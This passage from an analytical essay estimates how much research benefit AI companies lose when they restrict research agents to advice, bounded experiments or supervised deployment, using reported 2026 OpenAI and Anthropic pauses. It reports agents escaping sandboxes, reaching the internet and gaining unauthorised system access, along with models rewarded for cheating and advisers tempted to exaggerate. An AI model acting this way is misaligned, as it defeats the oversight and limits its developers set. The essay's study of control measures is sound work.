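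OpenAI did not publish the totals behind these percentages, but we can estimate each group's share of computing power from them. For a 17.2% rise to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as Astra. Out of every 100 GPU-hours used before August 7, Astra would have used about 25.5 and the other models 74.5. A week later, Astra would have used 10.4 and the others 87.3, for a total of 97.7, which is a fall of only about 2%.

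A 2% fall in computing power could still mean a much larger loss of useful research. Astra lost about 15 GPU-hours out of every 100, and the other models gained about 13. The loss depends on how valuable the Astra work was and how useful the extra work on other models was:

| Value of each extra hour on other models | Loss if an hour on Astra was worth the same as a usual hour on other models | Loss if it was worth three times as much |
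|---|---|---|
| Same as a usual hour on those models | 2% | 21% |
| Half as much | 9% | 26% |
| Nothing | 15% | 30% |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these is closest. A company probably most wants to do research on its newest model, which points to the right-hand column. But researchers usually have more ideas than they have chips to test them, so they could probably make good use of the extra hours on other models.

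The 2% figure also leaves out an earlier drop. OpenAI reports a "sharp decline" in computing power for reinforcement learning after July 20, while teams adapted their work to the new environment, but gives no number. The "further" fall in August started from that lower level, so the August figures alone understate the effect of the restrictions.

The changes in August may also have other causes. Teams whose work had stopped in July were returning to it, so the other models might have gained computing power even if Astra had lost none. Between July 20 and August 6, tests of the new safety and security measures used most of the computing power that went to Astra experiments, so some of the later drop may reflect the end of those tests.

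Growth in OpenAI's supply of chips probably explains little of a change within one week. If the company's computing power tripled every year, it would grow by about 2% in a week, but almost sixfold over the 19 months from January 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI began tracking the number of experiments per active experimenter in January 2025, and the number reached a record in August 2026. Researchers with far more chips could set a record even in a month when restrictions slowed their work considerably.

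The record has other weaknesses as a measure of research. It counts small tests and large trials equally, so a researcher who replaced one blocked Astra run with ten tests on a small model would raise the count. It also leaves out anyone who ran no experiments because of the restrictions. Still, the record does show that experimentation at OpenAI didn't collapse.

### Cheap or ineffective?

OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and is put to other uses. The Next Web interprets the same numbers less favorably, saying that a safety restriction shifted computing power within the company without slowing its use.

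Which reading matters more depends on the restriction's purpose. If the aim is to keep one dangerous model away from sensitive systems, the restriction still works when researchers use the chips for something else, and the company loses only the difference in value between the two kinds of work. If the aim is to slow AI research as a whole, using the chips for other work defeats much of the purpose.

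Substitution was also possible only because OpenAI restricted some models more than others. Researchers who could not use Astra as before could train and test an older model instead. If a company stopped all its models from running code, researchers could still use the chips for experiments they launched themselves, but they could not pass the work to a less restricted AI.

OpenAI's experience can't show what a company would lose by limiting AI to advice, because its agents could still run code in restricted environments and learn from the results, except during a short gap after July 20. That makes them bounded experimenters. OpenAI's researchers mainly lost time while engineers rebuilt the environments, along with some freedom to use the newest model.

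OpenAI said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures for either, and a company has some reason to stress what it has sacrificed for safety. But the description is plausible, because the August figures don't include engineers' time, the decline in July or the delay to the largest run.

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors, although the share varies a lot between workloads. A team with a fixed budget that had to monitor everything could do about 17% less work, since 100 ÷ 1.2 is about 83. Forkast calls this a permanent new cost and expects rivals with similar models to face it too. The cost could fall if monitoring becomes more efficient. It comes from supervising agents that keep their access, so a company whose AI only gave advice would need less monitoring, but its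 people would have to do more of the work.

### The second pause

The August restrictions turned out to be too weak. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on September 20, an agent that was not supposed to have internet access managed to use a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and stopped all inference for its most capable models, so nobody could run them. Because the August restrictions still had a gap, adequate restrictions may have greater drawbacks than they did.

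OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had begun by September 25, so it lasted between 6 and 11 days. Researchers could then use the most advanced models internally again, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access while training its frontier models.

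This pause could have been more informative than the first, because researchers couldn't use the best models at all, even for advice. OpenAI has not published a comparison of output before, during and after the pause, which would put a rough upper limit on what it would lose in a week or so by restricting those models to advice. That limit wouldn't apply to a longer restriction, because researchers can fill a week, but not a year, with analysing old results.

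EconoTimes reported that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose 62% between September and October. The pause may also explain part of that rise, because researchers could not use the most capable models in the last days of September.

### Pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic has slowed its own research several times in 2026, and it reports the effect mainly as lost time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic (2026) published at the end of August, describes two pauses in reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei described two more measures in a November 30 essay, which Johnson (2026) covers in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

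| What Anthropic restricted | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to the reinforcement learning environments used for its main models | From April | About a month |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | After the incidents it reported in July | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| Full internal use of a new frontier model | Before the November essay | Not published |
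| The start of pretraining for its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

A reinforcement learning environment is a task together with the software and scoring that a model uses to practise it. By spring, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. The April freeze stopped both people and AI from changing them, so it shows what a company loses when it closes part of its training code to all changes.

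During that month, Anthropic rebuilt the software behind the environments, and staff tested and repaired their own environments. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Training on those tasks would have wasted computing power and might have taught a model to cheat. Any assessment of the delay should therefore account for the failed or flawed runs that the company avoided, though it gives no estimate of these.

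Anthropic's public measures of activity hardly reflect the freeze. The eightfold rise in merged code dates from the second quarter, which included the freeze. In the same period, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. The code they wrote in those roles also counts towards the total. Since the total doesn't reveal a month-long freeze or a large reassignment of staff, it probably can't show how much a restriction on agents slows research.

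The summer pauses followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or better monitoring. Like OpenAI, Anthropic restricted part of its training and let the rest continue, but it published no figures on where the computing power went.

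Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but said slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable rather than ad hoc (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Predictable pauses would also give better evidence of how losing access affects research, because a company that knew the date in advance could record its researchers' output beforehand and compare teams that lost access with teams that kept it.

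Anthropic did not delay pretraining in response to any incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to other projects, including alignment. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead over a rival.

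The loss in capability should be smaller than the loss in time, because researchers can keep improving the training method while they wait. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold a year, and at that rate six weeks of progress would make a run about 23% more efficient. Anthropic probably gains less this time, because it has moved some of the people who find such improvements to other work.

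Amodei also says that Anthropic limited internal use of a new frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He groups this with other "costly delays" but gives no figure. It is the closest of the four to a restriction on research agents, because staff had less use of a more capable model that already existed.

Anthropic plans to make this kind of delay a rule. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. How much research output a company loses to such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose a company gets a new model every 90 days and uses the old one during the wait. If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, the company loses about 1.4% of its output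 over those 90 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the loss is about 8%.

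## Which arrangements between advice and full access keep most of the benefit?

When OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their agents in 2026, in most cases they removed only part of the agents' access. A company that wanted a permanent restriction would probably also look for something between advice and full access. People were already disputing whether that can work before research agents existed, and the dispute began over whether a very capable AI needs to act at all.

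### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected such an AI to act on the world in pursuit of a goal, but Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that it could be a tool instead. An agent and a tool both work out which action would best serve some aim. The agent then takes that action, while the tool only displays it, as Google Maps displays a route for the user to follow.

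Some people objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could tell people what to collect and why, or use a fixed set of safe actions. People could then drop particular review steps as they gained confidence. He also thought that a tool could take part in improving itself, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. He expected that developers who would release an agent to win a race would also ignore safety theory, so he saw security that stopped them as the remedy.

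In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, classed the proposal as a planning oracle, an AI that answers questions with plans. *Tools want to become agents* raises the difficulty that the best plan makes good use of everything the AI's owner has, including the AI itself. If an AI researcher asks a good adviser how to finish a project sooner, the honest answer may be to give the adviser access to the cluster, even if it has no bad intent.

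The essayist Gwern Branwen made a broader case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued partly on economic grounds that, by Amdahl's law, the faster an AI is, the more its owner gains by removing a slow person from the process. People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, strong players once improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

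Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because an AI learns more if it can choose its own data, decide how long to compute and design its own experiments. Suppose a training run becomes unstable when a setting that ranges from 0 to 1 exceeds some unknown value. To find that value to within a thousandth, a researcher needs about 1,000 evenly spaced runs if they are all planned in advance, but only ten if the researcher sees each result before choosing the next run, because each run can then halve the remaining range.

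But the AI doesn't need permission to change shared training code for this. It only has to see each result and choose the next test. If there are only ten results, a person could easily pass them on. Many of Branwen's other examples, such as choosing training data, learning rates or a network design, could take place on an isolated machine. So the argument is strong against limiting AI to advice when a problem takes thousands of tests, but much weaker against letting it experiment within limits. Karnofsky's fixed set of safe actions might even include such experiments.

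*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI research as a set of tasks, such as searching for a better network design or testing a new component, that separate AI services could do. These services would improve the technology used in later services, so progress could compound without any one system redesigning itself. People would slow this process if they took part in every step, but they could stay outside the loop and still set the goals, assess the results and watch for trouble without delaying it.

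Drexler's case for combining speed with safety assumes that basic research need not affect the world directly. A training method has no direct effect until somebody uses it, but AI companies put their best methods into their next models, along with any faults those methods have. Drexler also left open what people should watch for, and accepted that there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents.

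### An adviser without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to make the AI itself more trustworthy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. It would help scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and help people build even smarter AI, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

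They argue that probabilities are enough to design experiments. For example, if the AI gives one experiment a 50% chance of success and another a 99% chance, the first will probably teach researchers more. Its result carries one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, while the second's carries 0.08 bits on average. Researchers could use such estimates to choose experiments, and the AI would not have to run any of them.

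The latest version of the proposal is a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), for a Predictor that answers questions with probabilities. Its training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain people's goals and opinions instead of adopting them. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after people use it. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

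Separate, auditable code handles any actions, such as web searches. The Predictor also estimates how much an answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and the system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set limit.

For AI research, this design would help prevent an AI from slanting its advice to suit its own goals, but it wouldn't reduce the time people need to carry out the advice. The proof also doesn't cover human misuse, honest errors or a larger agent built around the Predictor. If a company connected the Predictor to code that launches training jobs, the proof wouldn't apply to the resulting agent. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025, is now researching such agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

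Nobody knows how good a Scientist AI would be at research. The training rule excludes some of the reinforcement learning that has made agents more capable. The 2026 paper sets requirements for labelling the training data but gives no finished method. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built. A critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, doubts that the method will work and expects that, if it did, the system would have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. Until there is a system to test, companies can learn more from arrangements already in use.

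### Hypotheses for people to test

Google's Co-Scientist proposes ideas, and people run the experiments. *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) describes it as a group of Gemini agents that generate, evaluate and refine hypotheses. A tool built on it has the agents debate competing hypotheses in an "idea tournament" and links its claims to published papers. Researchers have used Co-Scientist to study antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis, but Matias gives no figure for how much faster or better their research became.

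This arrangement suits biology because its experiments are slow. If a laboratory experiment takes six weeks and a person needs a day to read the AI's suggestion and set the experiment up, that day adds about 2% to the total time. With a five-minute training run, the same day would make each round 289 times as long. Co-Scientist's way of working would therefore delay an AI company's month-long training runs only a little, but its small tests a great deal.

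Google has also tried AI advice on machine learning research. Its Paper Assistant Tool reviewed more than 10,000 papers in trials at scientific conferences, including the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS. Matias reports that its comments helped many authors find gaps in their theory or run new experiments. This advice comes late in a project, after the author has chosen the question and done most of the work.

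Advice of this kind is least reliable when people have to choose between untested ideas. A tournament can remove a hypothesis that contradicts known results, but Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of written ideas mostly failed to predict how the projects turned out. Better debate between agents might not solve that problem.

Developers could also make the problem worse by rewarding an adviser for how much the model actually improves. Suppose one idea would improve a model by 10 points but researchers are only 30% likely to try it, while another would improve it by 4 points and they are 90% likely to try it. The expected improvement is 3 points from the first idea and 3.6 from the second, so the adviser earns more by recommending the weaker idea or exaggerating the stronger one. Drexler suggests judging advice by the results it would have if people followed it. The first idea would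 then score 10 and the second 4, and the adviser would gain nothing from persuading anyone. But he warns that advisers competing for users may still come to favour appealing advice over good advice.

### Code for people to deploy

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that sped up a matrix operation in Gemini's training, goes further. It writes many versions of a program, runs and scores them, and uses the best ones to write more. It cannot deploy the best version itself, because engineers make that decision. *The Loop Is Closing* (2026), a blog post, reports that AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, another common training calculation, 32% faster. Its improvement to data-centre scheduling continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

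AlphaEvolve is a proposer for Google's live systems but a bounded experimenter in its own test environment. If it had to ask a person to run every version, it could try only a small fraction of them. Its results therefore show that people can keep control of deployment without losing much of the benefit, but they don't show that an AI can manage without running code.

Human review sacrifices little of the benefit here because the changes are few and stay in use for a long time. If an engineer spends a week checking a scheduling rule that then runs for a year, the company loses about 2% of the benefit. For everyday code, however, review has become a bottleneck because agents produce so much of it.

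However, the gain from any one change is limited. The faster matrix operation cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about 5% of that time, so improving it further could not have saved more than about 5%. To make training much faster, a company would need to improve many parts of the process, including parts that are hard to score.

Review also becomes harder as tests become less informative. Engineers can check that a faster calculation still gives the right answer, but a new reward function may pass every test and still teach a model something nobody wanted, so the reviewer has to understand the change itself.

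### One file and five minutes

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple bounded experimenter called autoresearch in March 2026. It lets an agent edit one file, the script that trains a small language model. The agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes and measures the model's loss on text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version. The agent decides what to try, while people choose the data, the score and the time limit.

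According to *The Loop Is Closing*, the agent made about 700 runs in two days and found roughly 20 improvements that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11%. On average, each improvement cut training time by about 0.6% and took 35 runs to find. Few researchers would run 35 experiments by hand for a gain that small, but an agent can find 20 such gains in two days.

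Red Hat, a software company, repeated the experiment on its own platform in April 2026, with Claude as the agent. Claude worked for more than 20 hours without help and made 198 runs. It kept 29 changes, which lowered the loss by 2.3%. If a person had spent 15 minutes approving each five-minute run, the 198 runs would have taken just over eight working days.

The short runs also limited the compute wasted on bad ideas. In one run, Claude made the model use the same parameters for its input and output layers, and the loss more than tripled. The run took five minutes on one chip, and Claude then restored the old script.

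The 29 changes lowered the loss by an average of only 0.08% each, so some of the gains may have been luck. Testing the changes again on a larger model, as Karpathy did, is a good safeguard because a lucky result is unlikely to repeat.

The time limit also affects which ideas work best. Claude found that fitting more training steps into the five minutes consistently worked better than using a larger model, but that may be poor advice for a month-long run, which has plenty of time for both. The type of chip matters too. In five minutes, the unmodified script completed 943 steps on an Nvidia H100 but only 384 on the older A100. An agent that optimises for five minutes on one chip may therefore find improvements that are useful only under those conditions.

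The improvements also tend to be modest. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun, for example, beat the human record by at most 2%. But people had already spent a long time refining the method these agents worked on, so the small gains are weak evidence of what agents could achieve on a newer problem under the same arrangement.

### Small runs for agents, large runs for people

A company can give agents longer runs and more freedom to change the code while people still decide whether to launch anything large. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) tested the first half of this arrangement. Agents based on Claude Sonnet worked on four deep learning projects for more than 30 days and completed over 500 rounds of experiments, each on a single chip. A person set each project's goal and limits in a brief that the agents could not change. The agents also had to do a very short trial run before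 every real run, which caught errors in 18% of the planned experiments.

In the most successful project, the agent improved the result by 52% over the starting point in more than 200 experiments. The percentage is hard to interpret, because Zhang doesn't name the measure and had no human team for comparison. But most of the improvement came in the first 50 experiments, so the agent would have achieved that much even with a quarter as many runs.

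People gave the agents new instructions about once every three to five days, mainly to move to a different family of models. Each project ran two to four experiments a day, so even if every project needed its own instructions, a person made only one decision for every 6 to 20 experiments. This is close to what Drexler meant by placing human guidance outside the loop.

The value to a company of discoveries made on small models depends on how many of them carry over to large ones, and the evidence on this is mixed. Karpathy's 20 improvements carried over, but only to models that are still tiny by commercial standards. Some of the safety methods that Anthropic's agents found worked on larger models, but one brought no clear gain. In the invented reinforcement learning project, the final run used 60,000 times as much computing power as a small test, and nobody has published a test of whether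 agents' discoveries hold up across so wide a gap.

Small tests can be useful even if they are often wrong. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 ideas would improve a large model, and that a small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. It passes 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones. People then launch 26 large trials instead of 100 and still find 8 of the 10 good ideas. If the small test passed half of the good ideas and half of the bad ones, it would be no better than choosing at random.

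An agent that could launch the large trials itself would face the same odds, because it would have the same test results. It would mainly save the time people take to approve the trials. If each trial lasts three days and a person takes a day to approve all 26 together, the company loses one day in total. If each trial depends on the result of the last, each needs its own approval, and the company loses a day per trial.

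Some ideas work only on large models and will fail a small test. People can reduce this loss by reserving part of the budget for ideas that failed the small test but that they have good reason to expect will work better at scale. The agent can argue for these ideas as an adviser. If a problem appears only in a large model, the agent may have to work on that model directly, as Claude Sonnet 5 did at Anthropic.

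### Why these arrangements need a quick score

| Arrangement | Level of access | Research it serves well | Research it serves poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses for people to test | Adviser, or reader if it can search past results | Slow experiments and early choices of direction | Anything that takes hundreds of quick tests |
| Code for people to deploy | Proposer for live systems, bounded experimenter in testing | Faster calculations, scheduling and other parts with reliable tests | Large numbers of small changes, and changes whose effects tests miss |
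| One file and five-minute runs | Bounded experimenter | Tuning a training method against a fixed score | Ideas that need long runs, new data or changes elsewhere in the code |
| Small runs for agents, large runs for people | Bounded experimenter with a larger budget | New training methods that can prove themselves on small models | Effects that appear only at scale, and faults in live systems |

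With an automatic score, a program can discard failed experiments before anyone looks at them. If a person needs 15 minutes to judge a result, checking the 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found takes five hours, while checking all 700 runs would take 175. Matias explains that Google's Empirical Research Assistance, which searches through thousands of versions of a scientific program, also starts with a well-defined problem and a way to score the answers.

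The subject of the research matters much less than the score. According to *The Loop Is Closing*, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, used Karpathy's loop to make software display pages faster. The agent made 93 changes that cut memory allocations by 61% and made rendering 53% faster.

Open-ended research has no such score. Zhang says the "correct" next experiment is undefined in this kind of work, which makes agents hard to evaluate. An agent can still run experiments inside a fixed environment, but a person has to decide what the results mean and whether the question was worth asking. A company that limits agents to small experiments probably loses little on this kind of research at present, because the agents are limited more by their judgement than by their access. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plenty of freedom and still wrote papers that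 reviewers rejected.

In live debugging, by contrast, the limits on the agent's access themselves cause the loss. If an isolated copy of the system doesn't reproduce the fault, a person has to make each change that the agent proposes to test. If finding a fault takes 30 tests of two minutes each, an agent working alone needs an hour. If a person adds ten minutes to each test, the search takes six hours. On a run with 8,000 chips, the extra five hours waste 40,000 chip-hours, ten times the budget for all the small runs in the invented project.

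### How much of the benefit remains

The 100-day project used earlier to compare advice with access can show roughly how much these limits slow the work. A full-access agent speeds up 90 of the 100 days tenfold. Suppose that 10 of those 90 days are for work on the live cluster or on large runs, and that people do this work at the old speed. The agent's 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as without AI.

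A team with this arrangement would finish about 36 projects in the time an unaided team needs for ten. It would therefore provide about 60% of the extra projects that full access makes possible, compared with 13% for advice. The share would rise to 76% if only five days needed the live cluster or large runs, and would fall below half if more than about 14 days did.

These figures somewhat understate how much benefit remains under the limits, because people can still ask the AI for advice when they repair a live system. The figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that experiments on small models are as useful as the ones a full-access agent would run. This assumption is reasonable for research that can be scored quickly, since a full-access agent would start with small tests anyway.

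No company has published how much of its research time goes to work that agents could do only on live systems. OpenAI's agents do a growing amount of run monitoring and technical help, which suggests the share is not negligible. But much of that work is reading logs, and some repairs only restart a failed job with the same code and settings. A company could learn from its records of past incidents how often a repair needed more than such a restart.
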